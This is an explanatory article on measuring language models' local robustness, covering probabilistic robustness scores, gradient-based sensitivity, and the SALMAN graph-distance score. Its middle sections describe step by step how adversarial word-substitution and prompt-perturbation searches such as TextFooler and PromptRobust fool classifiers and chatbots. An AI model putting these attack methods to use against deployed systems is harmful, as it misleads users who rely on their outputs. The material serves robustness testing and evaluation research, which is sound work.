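# Measuring a language model's local robustness from outside, without hand-designed adversarial examples

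## What does it mean to measure local robustness from outside a model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots run on such models, and so do many classifiers, which are programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. A model is locally robust at a given input if its output stays the same, or nearly the same, for all small changes to that input, such as a typo, a synonym or a rewording. Researchers often test this by constructing an adversarial example, a changed copy of the input that keeps the meaning and makes the model fail. Other methods test it without constructing such examples or changing the model. Some compare distances between inputs with distances between the corresponding outputs, some count the outcomes for many randomly changed copies of the input, and some apply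 statistical tests to free-text answers.

### From text to label

Suppose a model classifies the sentence "The plot is thin but the cast is a delight" as positive or negative. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, chosen so that similar words lie close together. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes new vectors, called hidden states, from those it receives. Finally, the model converts the results into confidence scores, one probability for each possible label or, when it writes text, for each possible next token. A classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

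Every step uses parameters, which are numbers set during training. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, tested sentiment classifiers with 110 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when a parameter or one coordinate of an embedding changes slightly. Computing it normally requires access to the model's internals.

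### Strict and probabilistic local robustness

Write x₀ for the input in question, as a vector, and N(x) for the confidence scores that the model N computes for an input x. The expression arg max N(x) stands for the label with the highest score. In the definition that Levy and colleagues use, a model is locally robust at x₀ within the distance ε (epsilon) if

arg max N(x) = arg max N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε

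The bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change in any single coordinate, so the condition must hold for every input whose coordinates are all within ε of the original's.

Probabilistic local robustness (plr) puts a probability in the place of "every":

plr(N, x₀) = P[ arg max N(x) = arg max N(x₀) ], for x drawn at random within the distance ε

Strict local robustness is a yes-or-no property, while this measure is a number between 0 and 1. A strictly robust model scores 1, but a model can also score 1 without being strictly robust, because it could go wrong only at isolated points, which have probability zero in a continuous region.

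Both formulas come from work on images, where a small shift in every coordinate gives another valid image. A small shift in a word's embedding seldom gives the embedding of another word, so Levy and colleagues reinterpret ε for text. They pick random positions in a sentence and swap in words whose similarity to the original word, according to a separate set of embeddings, exceeds 1 − ε. They set ε to 0.35, which makes the threshold 0.65. The region around the sentence is then a finite set of slightly changed copies, or variants. The score depends on how the evaluator makes and draws these variants, and a model that scores high on synonym swaps may not score high on typos. Swaps that pass the similarity threshold can also change a sentence's meaning. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, and when a swap reverses the sense of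 a review, the model is right to change its label.

The two definitions can give very different results. In an invented example, an evaluator draws 1,000 variants of one film review. The model labels the original and 972 of the variants positive, and the other 28 variants negative. Its probabilistic score is 97.2%, but it fails strict local robustness, as it would have with a single negative label.

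If the 1,000 variants are all the changes that the evaluator allows, 97.2% is exact. If they are a random sample from a larger set, it is an estimate, with a 95% margin of about plus or minus one percentage point. A single flip in a sample disproves strict robustness, but no sample can prove it. Even if none of the 1,000 labels had flipped, the true share of flips could still be as high as 0.3% at the same confidence level, which would mean 3,000 failures in a set of a million variants. These failures matter more when an attacker chooses the changes, because the attacker needs to find only one, while customers who mistype at random would rarely hit any.

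### One input or a whole dataset, stable or correct

The invented score is close to the 97.18% that Levy and colleagues report for the better of their two classifiers on the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews. But that figure is an average over the whole dataset, so it doesn't show how robustness varies between sentences. An average of 97.2% could come from a dataset in which the label flips on 28 of each sentence's 1,000 variants, or from a dataset of 1,000 sentences in which 972 never flip and 28 flip on every variant. Someone deciding which inputs need a human check would treat the two cases very differently.

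Accuracy on a perturbed dataset, probably the most familiar robustness measure, loses even more information. The evaluator changes each test item, often just once, and counts the correct answers. If 30 answers go from right to wrong and 25 go from wrong to right, the count falls by only five, although 55 answers have changed.

*SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one score to rank individual inputs by fragility and another, taken from earlier work, to judge whole models. The whole-model score is computed over a full dataset for one type of change at a time. For BERT, a small language model, after ordinary training on each task, deleting the nouns gives a whole-model score of 0.92 on SST-2 and 0.18 on CoLA, a dataset of sentences to judge as grammatical or not. Part of that gap may have little to do with fragility, because deleting the nouns often makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical,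 which changes the right answer on CoLA.

Robustness under either definition is separate from correctness, because both compare the model's answer on a variant with its answer on the original, not with the true label. A model that reads a sarcastic review as praise, and does so for all 1,000 variants, gets a perfect score despite being wrong every time. If it classified one variant correctly, its score would fall.

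In their SST-2 experiment, Levy and colleagues count something slightly different from what they define. They count a variant as passing if the model gives the correct label a confidence above 0.50. If the model classifies the original sentence correctly, this count agrees with the definition, because there are only two labels. If the model consistently misclassifies a sentence, the definition yields 100% but the experiment's count yields zero. The published average of 97.18% therefore mixes stability with accuracy, and readers cannot tell from it how much each contributes.

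### What a method has to see

In the technical sense, external evaluation means measuring a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. In AI governance, the phrase usually means that the evaluators come from outside the company that built the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the governance sense and sorts these evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels.

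There are robustness methods at all of these levels of access. Counting changed labels needs only the model's answers. RoMA, the estimator that produced Levy and colleagues' figures, uses confidence scores, and the SALMAN score uses hidden states. First order local Influence, a sensitivity measure from *Breach in the Shield* by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), requires gradients. The last column of the table gives the level at which Charnock and colleagues place each kind of access.

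| What the method needs | What the evaluator obtains | Example | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text output only | The answer as a user sees it | Counting changed labels | Black-box |
| Confidence scores | Probabilities of labels or next tokens | RoMA | Grey-box |
| Hidden states | Vectors from chosen layers | SALMAN score | Grey-box |
| Gradients | Rates of change of the output | First order local Influence | White-box |
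| Changes to parameters | A model that behaves differently | Further training; setting parameters to zero | Grey-box or white-box, depending on the change |

The colour labels are less settled than they appear in the table. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access may add only the output's probability. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it covers logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not the model's internals. Levy and colleagues describe RoMA as a method for black-box models, yet it needs confidence scores, which Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box. It is safer to state what access a method requires than to rely on its label.

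"Without modifying parameters" is a weaker condition than "black-box". Cheng and colleagues accurately describe the SALMAN score as an evaluation that leaves the model's internal parameters unchanged. They freeze the model, switch off its random elements and pass each text through it. They then read out what the attention mechanism computes in the first and last layers, and combine the values from each layer into one vector per text. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's server and read the replies cannot do this with that company's model.

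Most outside evaluators are in roughly that position. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access is typical of current third-party evaluations. Even confidence scores, such as token probabilities, are often missing. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they turn the model's reasoning off. Developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither model returns token probabilities. Anthropic's interface for using Claude models with OpenAI's software always leaves the token probability field empty, according to *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's documentation.

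Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about sharing them. Without them, the evaluator mainly loses efficiency and resolution. Counting labels still works, but a drop in confidence from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the label unchanged, and an evaluator who sees only text has to repeat the same prompt many times to notice it.

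### First order local Influence, a measure from inside

With full access an evaluator can ask which parts of a model or an input make the answer fragile. First order local Influence (FI) is a measure for this purpose. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Breach in the Shield*, an earlier version of the conference paper, set out the construction. They add a small vector ω to some component: a single parameter, a pixel of an image, or some coordinates of a token's embedding. They then follow the quantity

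f(ω) = −log P(the model's original answer, given ω)

which grows as the model loses confidence in that answer. A raw gradient of f would depend on the units in which one happens to express the component. FI instead divides the squared change in f by the squared distance that ω moves the model's whole set of answer probabilities, lets ω shrink towards zero, and takes the direction in which the ratio is largest. The result has a closed form:

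FI = ∇fᵀ G⁻¹ ∇f

In this formula, ∇f is the gradient of f at ω = 0. The matrix G measures how strongly each direction of change shifts the answer probabilities. It is the sum, over all possible answers y, of P(y) · ∇log P(y) · ∇log P(y)ᵀ. In large models G often has no inverse, so Dai and colleagues then restrict the calculation to the directions in which it does. Rescaling a component changes the length of the ordinary gradient but leaves FI unchanged. For statistical models in general, *Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* (2008) already contains the same ratio and maximum, along with a proof of the invariance.

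FI is calculated separately for each input, because the answer probabilities depend on the input. To rank parameters, Dai and colleagues average it over a dataset. They tested such a ranking by setting parameters of Qwen2, an open model, to zero and giving it multiple-choice questions in geography. Zeroing the 1% with the highest FI pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. Zeroing a random 5% made little difference, though they drew the random parameters from those with lower FI, which widens the contrast somewhat. When the models had to write longer answers, the effect varied a great deal. With 6% of its parameters zeroed, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 0.09 on a measure of word overlap when those parameters had high FI and 0.41 when they were random, compared with 1 for the intact model. For Llama2-13B, the scores were 0.52 and 0.59.

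On the input side, the image results are clearer. Dai and colleagues masked the ten most sensitive patches of each picture for Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text. Accuracy on questions about actions fell from 81% to 32%. When they chose the patches by the size of the ordinary gradient instead, it fell only to 66%. Masking the most sensitive patches also hurt performance where the model had been highly accurate, lowering accuracy on questions about celebrities from 88% to 67%.

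For text, they altered the most sensitive 0.1% of the coordinates in the first token's embedding. FI led to the lowest accuracy in 13 of 16 comparisons. But in the two larger models it beat the better rival by at most about one percentage point, and accuracy was close to chance with every method. This is weak evidence that FI finds the fragile spots in a text better than simpler gradients do.

Computing FI does not change any parameters either; only the test with zeros did. It does require gradients, and Dai and colleagues state that the method does not apply to models whose gradients are unavailable. FI also differs from the two definitions of local robustness because it measures the model's response to a vanishingly small change, without setting a distance ε or counting flipped labels. A component can have a high FI even if no permitted change to it would alter the answer, and a shifted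 embedding coordinate may not correspond to any word a user could type.

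## Why is designing an adversarial example for each input so laborious?

An adversarial example has to be text that someone could type, unlike a shifted embedding coordinate. The tester must therefore find replacement words that make the model fail without changing the text's meaning. Programs now do most of the searching, but checking the meaning is harder to automate, and people reject many of the examples the programs produce.

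### How a word-substitution search works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) describes TextFooler, a program that replaces words in a text until a classifier changes its label. TextFooler needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its parameters. One test sentence, from a film review, is "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

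TextFooler first ranks the words by their influence on the model's prediction. It deletes one word at a time, runs the model on the shortened sentence and records how far the confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the label, it adds the rise in confidence in the wrong label to the word's score. It then drops very common words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

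For the most influential word, the program lists up to 50 substitutes whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The program removes substitutes that are a different part of speech and tries each of the others in the sentence. A separate model, the sentence encoder, turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and the program discards any new sentence whose vector is too far from the original's.

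The classifier then labels the remaining sentences. If it mislabels any, the program picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, the program keeps the substitute that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. In the sentence above, the search replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier reversed its label.

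The ranking makes the attack much more effective. On a dataset of short film reviews, BERT classified 86% of the originals correctly but only 11.5% of TextFooler's versions. When Jin and colleagues changed the same proportion of words but chose them at random, BERT still classified 68.3% correctly.

### The size of the search

Suppose a review has 20 replaceable words and each has five acceptable synonyms. Every position then has six options, the original word and its five synonyms, so the number of possible versions is

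6²⁰ = 3,656,158,440,062,976

or about 3.7 quadrillion, including the original. A computer that classified 1,000 versions a second would need about 116,000 years to get through them. Each further replaceable word multiplies the total by six.

TextFooler uses an average of only 166 queries to BERT for reviews of about this length, because it chooses a replacement for one word before moving to the next. It therefore never tries most combinations, including pairs of swaps that do little separately but flip the label together. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared its search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered sentences and recombines the best ones. Under the same rules for acceptable changes, TextFooler's search succeeded on 91.1% of short film reviews and the genetic algorithm on 95.0%, so when one search fails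 on a sentence, another may still succeed. The genetic algorithm used more than 40 times as many queries.

### Why the work does not carry over

Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" is useless for a review that contains neither word. Even if another review contains "contrived", its label may depend on different words, so the program has to rank them again. Whether a substitute fits also depends on the sentence. Jin and colleagues report that their program replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another, because the two verbs are close in a different sense of "show".

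The effect of replacing a word also depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely change the sentiment of a film review, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" supports "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

Adversarial examples also transfer poorly between models. Jin and colleagues took altered film reviews that had fooled one of three classifiers and gave them to the other two, which classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. On SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the range was 49% to 68%. A tester who reused the examples on a new model would miss many of that model's failures.

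In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial examples for five standard language tasks. They attacked three models, all based on BERT or its relative RoBERTa, and kept only the examples that fooled all three, so that the attacks would transfer between models. This filter removed between 41% and 64% of the word-level examples, depending on the task. The finished benchmark, which also includes sentence-level changes and examples written by people, was hard for other models too. ELECTRA, which wasn't used in the search, averaged 93.16 on the ordinary tasks and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Such a collection helps find weaknesses that many models share, but it doesn't measure how stable a particular model is at a particular input.

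### How many examples survive a human check?

Wang and colleagues discarded about 90% of the generated examples, most of them before they reached an annotator. Their abstract says that around 90% change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but their own breakdown doesn't support this, because the figure includes examples discarded for any reason. The table gives the percentage of word-level examples lost at each stage, averaged over five attack programs and rounded.

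| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 62 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Inference, mixed genres (MNLI) | 41 | 39 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| Inference, news and Wikipedia (RTE) | 56 | 21 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 64 | 19 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
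| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 51 | 34 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Annotators rejected 53% to 71% of the examples they saw, or 10% to 14% of all the examples. Five people labelled each example they were shown, and Wang and colleagues kept it if at least four of them agreed and the majority label matched the original label. To qualify, annotators had to label 85% of a batch of ordinary examples correctly, and for MNLI only 33 of 100 recruits did.

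Even the lower figures probably overstate the damage that word swaps do. The tasks are difficult even without swaps. On 100 unaltered MNLI items, the qualified annotators' majority vote differed from the official label 15% of the time. The earlier filter may also have favoured bad examples, because a swap that actually turns praise into criticism is likely to flip all three models' labels and so count as a successful attack.

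Morris and colleagues asked people directly whether altered texts preserved the meaning of the originals, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those from an attack based on the genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In one case TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then labelled the review negative, which is arguably correct. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

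Jin and colleagues had reported much better results for the same program. Their judges gave the altered film reviews an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues suspect that part of the difference comes from how the question to judges was worded, since two sentences that differ in a few words can seem similar even when they mean different things.

They then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds and added the grammar checker. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% across five datasets. Much of BERT's apparent fragility had come from defining acceptable changes too loosely. The new rules may be too strict, because they also exclude some legitimate rewordings.

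Later human checks gave similar but less extreme results. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes a newer word-substitution program. Volunteers gave the original label to 77% of its news-topic examples and 84% of its MNLI examples. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants labelled the output of nine attacks. They chose the correct label for 71.86% of the adversarial texts and 88.78% of the originals. The gap of 17 percentage points measures the attacks' harm better than the raw error rate of 28%, because people also mislabel unaltered reviews. For five of the nine attacks, more than a quarter of the examples misled participants.

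### How much of the work is still manual?

People write some adversarial examples entirely by hand. AdvGLUE includes items from ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote sentences to fool a model, developers retrained the model on them, and the writers tried again. DeBERTa, the model with the best average on AdvGLUE, classified only 22.8% of the ANLI items correctly, compared with 63% to 75% of the word-level examples, depending on the type. But people wrote the ANLI items from scratch instead of making small changes to existing inputs, so a wrong answer may mean only that the item is difficult.

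For small changes to existing texts, programs now do most of the search. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted seven attacks to alter the instruction given to a model instead of the text it has to process. One altered instruction, such as a request to classify reviews that has a typo in its wording, can be used for a whole dataset. The attacks produced 4,788 altered prompts for 13 datasets, covering tasks from sentiment analysis to translation and mathematics. The two word-level attacks lowered performance by an average of 31% and 33% in the results table, although the introduction gives 39%. In a human study, at least 85% of participants found the prompts acceptable.

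The search still requires a lot of computation. Each adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset, so Zhu and colleagues cut the larger datasets down to 1,000 items or fewer. Searching directly against GPT-4 was too expensive, so they reused prompts optimised against ChatGPT. GPT-4's performance fell by 8% on average and ChatGPT's by 18%. Part of that difference may come from imperfect transfer, so it doesn't prove that GPT-4 was more robust. Sharing one instruction across a dataset also means that the test finds wordings that do damage on average, but gives little information about how close any single input is to failing.

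*SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has the model under test write its own adversarial sentences. It starts from a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples such as (Alan Turing, field of work, logic). It leaves each triple as it is or swaps one part for a wrong one, so the correct label is known without an annotator. A template turns the triple into a sentence, which the model has to rewrite so that the meaning stays the same but the model itself will misclassify it. An automatic filter then removes rewrites that are not fluent enough or differ too much from the original.

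People still have to supply the knowledge graph and the templates and set the filter's thresholds. Pei and colleagues chose their thresholds after looking at samples of 500 sentences. Their meaning threshold of 0.60 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between sentence embeddings. Morris and colleagues needed a similarity of 0.98 to satisfy human judges, but they used a different encoder, so the two similarities are not directly comparable.

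Another difficulty is that each model writes the adversarial examples it is tested on. On medical facts, accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points for Gemma2-2B and by 4.9 for the larger Gemma2-9B. Pei and colleagues suggest that the smaller model understands specialised text less well and so is harder to mislead with it. The smaller model may also have written weaker attacks, since the filter checks fluency and meaning but not difficulty.

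Software engineers have treated the same problem as one of automated testing. *Assessing the Robustness of LLM-based NLP Software via Automated Testing* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents AORTA, a framework that changes the instruction and the text together. Its new search method, Adaptive Beam Search, keeps several partly altered versions at a time, varies how many it keeps and can return to earlier ones. Across three classification datasets and five models, it found a successful test case for 86% of inputs on average. On news topics it succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 55% for the best older method.

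Its successor, *BASFuzz* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), handles translation, where there is no fixed list of labels to flip. It uses fuzz testing, in which a program feeds large numbers of mutated inputs to software and looks for faults. BASFuzz draws substitutes from a multilingual dictionary of related words and from embeddings, and looks for small changes that make the translation diverge. It reached a success rate of 90% while changing under 4% of the text on average, and took about 36 minutes less than the best competing method.

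BASFuzz measures divergence with BLEU, a score based on overlapping sequences of words, so a correct translation that uses different words can look like a failure. Xiao and colleagues assess the altered inputs by the proportion changed, fluency and the number of grammatical errors. None of these measures shows that a change preserved the meaning, so a tester relying on the success rate would still need people to read at least a sample of the cases.

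### What a concrete failure is good for

A successful search produces a text that a developer can read. In one case from Xiao and colleagues' work on AORTA, replacing "want" with "hope" and "debates" with "discussions" in a financial text changed ChatGPT's classification from negative, with 91% confidence, to positive, with 96%. In a case from BASFuzz, a slight change of wording led a system to translate a clause permitting someone to end a contract as one requiring them to. A lawyer could recognise the error at once, and a developer could add the clause to the tests that every new version must pass.

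A score based on distances may rank the same contract clause as fragile, but it doesn't show which wording causes the mistake or what the mistake is. Random variants can also expose such a wording if failures are common enough to appear in the sample.

Adding adversarial examples to a model's training data does not reliably make it more robust. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT with TextFooler's examples included, its accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues retrained with 7,382 TextFooler examples and, separately, with 825 examples from their stricter version. Neither set made a significant difference to robustness. A developer who retrains a model on known failures therefore has to search for adversarial examples again to learn whether it helped.

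## How can an input be scored without perturbing it?

The SALMAN score, proposed by Cheng and colleagues, rates a text without changing it by comparing it with similar texts from the same dataset. If two texts are close together in the model's first layer but far apart in its last, a small change to either text might also move the output a long way. SALMAN takes one pass per text, while a search for adversarial examples changes the text and reruns the model, often more than a hundred times per input. A newer measure, the token constraint bound, uses no other texts. It estimates how far a text's final hidden state can move before the probabilities of the next token shift.

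### Comparing distances at both ends of a model

The idea behind SALMAN comes from work on image classifiers. Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *SPADE*, defined the distance mapping distortion (DMD) of two inputs p and q as

DMD(p, q) = d_Y(p, q) / d_X(p, q)

Here d_X is the distance between the two inputs at the model's input end, and d_Y is their distance at its output end. A DMD of 4 means d_Y is four times d_X, and a DMD of 0.25 means it is a quarter of d_X. For two inputs that are very close, the DMD acts like a gradient but doesn't require computing one.

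SPADE measures distances on graphs because it assumes that the data lie near a manifold, a curved surface with few dimensions inside a space with many, and a straight line between two points can leave that surface. It builds one graph for the model's inputs and another for its outputs. In each graph, every image is a node with edges to its k nearest neighbours, and the distance between two images depends on the routes between them. All edges have the same weight, and k is large enough to keep each graph connected.

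*SAGMAN* (2024) extended the method to graph neural networks, which process data that already form a network. These data may not lie near a low-dimensional manifold, and the DMD has little meaning without one. SAGMAN therefore reduces the number of dimensions, while trying to preserve distances, before it builds the input and output graphs. These graphs are probabilistic graphical models, in which an edge represents a direct statistical dependence between two nodes.

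SALMAN uses the same kind of graph for language models. It condenses each text into a single vector, which is still as wide as the model's layers because there is no separate step for reducing dimensions. Cheng and colleagues assume that these vectors lie near a low-dimensional manifold but do not test this for text.

### Turning a text into one vector

Texts differ in length, and replacing a single token can cause a jump in the token embeddings, so SALMAN pools the tokens of each text. It starts from the output of the attention mechanism, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. Attention has several heads, which work in parallel. For a text with T tokens and a layer with H heads, the steps are

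Ā = (1/H) · Σ A_h  (the average over the heads)

α = softmax(Ā)  (one weight per token, with the weights adding up to 1)

v = Σ α_t · Ā_t  (the weighted sum over the tokens)

The first layer gives the text's input vector and the last layer gives its output vector. Cheng and colleagues don't explain how the middle step turns each token's row of numbers in Ā into a single weight, so anyone who reimplements the method has to guess.

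Pooling makes the vectors repeatable. When Cheng and colleagues ran BERT several times on the same texts from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, without fixing the random seed, the token embeddings from different runs had a cosine similarity of only 0.23, while the pooled vectors had a similarity of 1.00. With the seed fixed and the random elements switched off, the pooled vectors matched exactly, so any difference between two vectors must come from the texts.

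SALMAN compares only representations inside the model and does not use the label or the written answer. Two texts can have distant output vectors and still receive the same label.

### Effective resistance

SPADE and SALMAN measure distances in the graph by effective resistance. The effective resistance between nodes p and q is the voltage there would be between them if every edge were a resistor and a current of one ampere entered at p and left at q.

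In a chain of three nodes joined by 1-ohm resistors, the resistance between the ends is 2 ohms. Opposite corners of a square made of the same resistors are also two steps apart, but current flows between them along two 2-ohm routes, so the resistance is 1 ohm. Two texts thus count as closer when many chains of similar texts connect them.

In matrix form, the effective resistance is

R(p, q) = (e_p − e_q)ᵀ L⁺ (e_p − e_q)

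The vector e_p has a 1 in position p and zeros elsewhere. L is the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and the negative of each edge's weight in the corresponding off-diagonal positions. L has no inverse, so the formula uses the pseudoinverse L⁺ instead.

*SPADE* uses effective resistance instead of the more obvious shortest-path length because finding the shortest paths between all pairs of data points takes a great deal of computation for large datasets. When all edges have the same weight, effective resistance equals the shortest-path length if there is only one route between two points and is smaller otherwise. Its matrix form also makes it possible to bound the largest DMD without checking every pair.

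### Building and pruning the graphs

SALMAN first links each text to its nearest neighbours, between 10 and 70 of them in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Unlike SPADE, it gives the edges different weights. The weight of an edge is one divided by the squared distance between the two vectors:

w(p, q) = 1 / ‖x_p − x_q‖²

In electrical terms, the squared distance is the edge's own resistance. SALMAN then removes edges for which the ratio

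ρ(p, q) = R(p, q) / ‖x_p − x_q‖² = w(p, q) · R(p, q)

is small. If an edge is the only connection between two parts of the graph, ρ is 1. In a square of 1-ohm resistors, ρ is 0.75 for every edge, because some of the current takes the long way round. A value close to zero means that there are many good detours, so removing the edge hardly affects the other distances.

Cheng and colleagues derive this rule from an objective that the graph should maximise:

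F(Θ) = log det(Θ) − (1/c) · Tr(Xᵀ Θ X), with Θ = L + I/σ²

X contains the vectors of all the texts, I is the identity matrix, and c and σ² are constants. The first term of F rewards connections, and the second penalises heavy edges between texts whose vectors are far apart. Slightly raising the weight of one edge changes F at a rate of about R − 1/(c · w), which is positive only if ρ exceeds 1/c. Edges with ρ below 1/c lower F, so SALMAN prunes them.

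Exact resistances would take too long to compute for a large graph. SALMAN estimates them from a small number of vectors, merges nodes joined by low-resistance edges into clusters and keeps the edges between clusters. To test how well this pruning preserves distances, Cheng and colleagues applied it to two scientific citation networks and a network of political blogs. At the mildest setting, which they also used for most of their experiments on text, 68% to 80% of the edges remained. The new resistances correlated with the old ones at 0.90 to 0.96, but the relative error was 25% to 35%. Errors this large could matter for the score because SALMAN later cubes the DMD, which turns a 30% overestimate into a factor of 2.2.

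### The score, worked through on a square

For each text p, the score averages over a set of neighbours N(p):

SALMAN(p) = (1/|N(p)|) · Σ [ DMD(p, q)³ + DMD(p, q)⁻³ ], summed over all q in N(p)

The first term grows when the model stretches the distance to a neighbour, and the second grows when it shrinks that distance. With no distortion, both terms are 1 and the score is 2. A higher score means a more fragile text.

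In an example with four texts, the input graph is the square 1–2–3–4, with a 1-ohm resistor on each side. The output graph lacks the edge between 1 and 4, which leaves the chain 1–2–3–4. In the input graph, current between two adjacent corners can flow through the direct 1-ohm edge or the 3-ohm detour, so the resistance between them is (1 × 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.75 ohms.

| Pair | Input resistance | Output resistance | DMD | DMD³ + DMD⁻³ |
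|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.79 |
| 2–3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.79 |
| 3–4 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.33 | 2.79 |
| 1–4 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 64.02 |

Text 1 has neighbours 2 and 4, so its score is (2.79 + 64.02)/2, or about 33.4, and Text 4 has the same score. Texts 2 and 3 each score about 2.8. This is slightly above 2, although their own edges are intact, because the current can no longer take a detour.

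This calculation uses the neighbours in the input graph. Cheng and colleagues define N(p) as the neighbours of p "in G_X and G_Y", the input and output graphs, which can mean two things. If a neighbour has to appear in both graphs, the pair 1–4 drops out. All four texts then score 2.8, and the largest distortion in the dataset has no effect. If one graph is enough, the scores are the same as above, and the method also detects texts that start far apart and end up as neighbours. The second reading fits the purpose of the score better, but Cheng and colleagues don't specify which they mean.

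The formula also treats a DMD of 1 as neutral, which makes sense only if distances in the first and last layers are on the same scale. Cheng and colleagues describe no step that ensures this. Doubling the length of every vector in the last layer would quadruple all squared distances there, and therefore all DMDs. A pair whose squared distance had shrunk to a quarter would then count as undistorted, and an undistorted pair would contribute 64 to the score. The ranking of the texts could change even though the model's relative distances stayed the same.

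### Distortion that a good model should have

A model that stretches small differences may overreact to a typo. But a sentiment classifier has to stretch some of them, such as the difference between "good" and "bad" in two otherwise identical reviews. SALMAN does not use labels, so it cannot distinguish this useful stretching from the harmful kind.

Counting shrinkage as fragility is harder to justify, because a model that moves texts closer together does not violate local robustness. A classifier, for example, should give similar outputs for differently worded praise. Shrinkage becomes a problem when it erases a difference that should matter, such as a "not" in the middle of a long sentence. Cheng and colleagues defend the extra term mainly with experiments, in which it usually sharpened the contrast between texts ranked as robust and those ranked as fragile.

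### Bounds on the largest and smallest distortion

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector whose direction the matrix leaves unchanged, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix lengthens or shortens it. Write L_X and L_Y for the Laplacians of the input and output graphs and λ_max for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Then

largest DMD ≤ λ_max(L_Y⁺ L_X)

smallest DMD ≥ 1 / λ_max(L_X⁺ L_Y)

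The first bound comes from SPADE and the second from SALMAN, and both use the same step. The DMD of a pair is a ratio of two expressions in the vector e_p − e_q, which has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. Finding the pair with the largest ratio requires trying them all. Maximizing the ratio over every vector whose entries add up to zero gives an eigenvalue, which a computer can find much faster. These vectors include every e_p − e_q, so the eigenvalue is at least as large as the largest DMD.

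In the example with the square, the first bound is 4, which equals the DMD of the pair 1–4. The second bound is 1, while the smallest DMD is 1.33.

In *SPADE*, Cheng and colleagues use the first eigenvalue to score a whole model's robustness, with higher values meaning lower robustness. They show that this eigenvalue is at least as large as the best Lipschitz constant, the smallest number K such that no output distance exceeds K times the corresponding input distance. The eigenvalue is also an upper bound on how much the model can weaken the links between one group of inputs and the rest. If six edges connect a group to the other inputs in the input graph and only one does in the output graph, the eigenvalue must be at least 6.

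These bounds hold only for the data points in the graph. Unless the evaluator adds a misspelt copy of a review to the graph, the model's output could change sharply in response to the typo without breaking either bound. The eigenvalues of these graphs therefore cannot establish strict local robustness.

### Where the cube comes from

SPADE scores individual images with eigenvectors, not with the cubed DMD. Cheng and colleagues try to show in *SALMAN* that the two approaches agree. Let λ_i be the eigenvalues of L_Y⁺ L_X and v_i its eigenvectors, and let the columns of V be the leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by √λ_i. The matrix W does the same for L_X⁺ L_Y. The claim is

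‖Vᵀ(e_p − e_q)‖² + ‖Wᵀ(e_p − e_q)‖² ∝ DMD(p, q)³ + DMD(p, q)⁻³

The proof writes e_p − e_q as a combination of related vectors u_i, with coefficients α_i. Two formulas follow:

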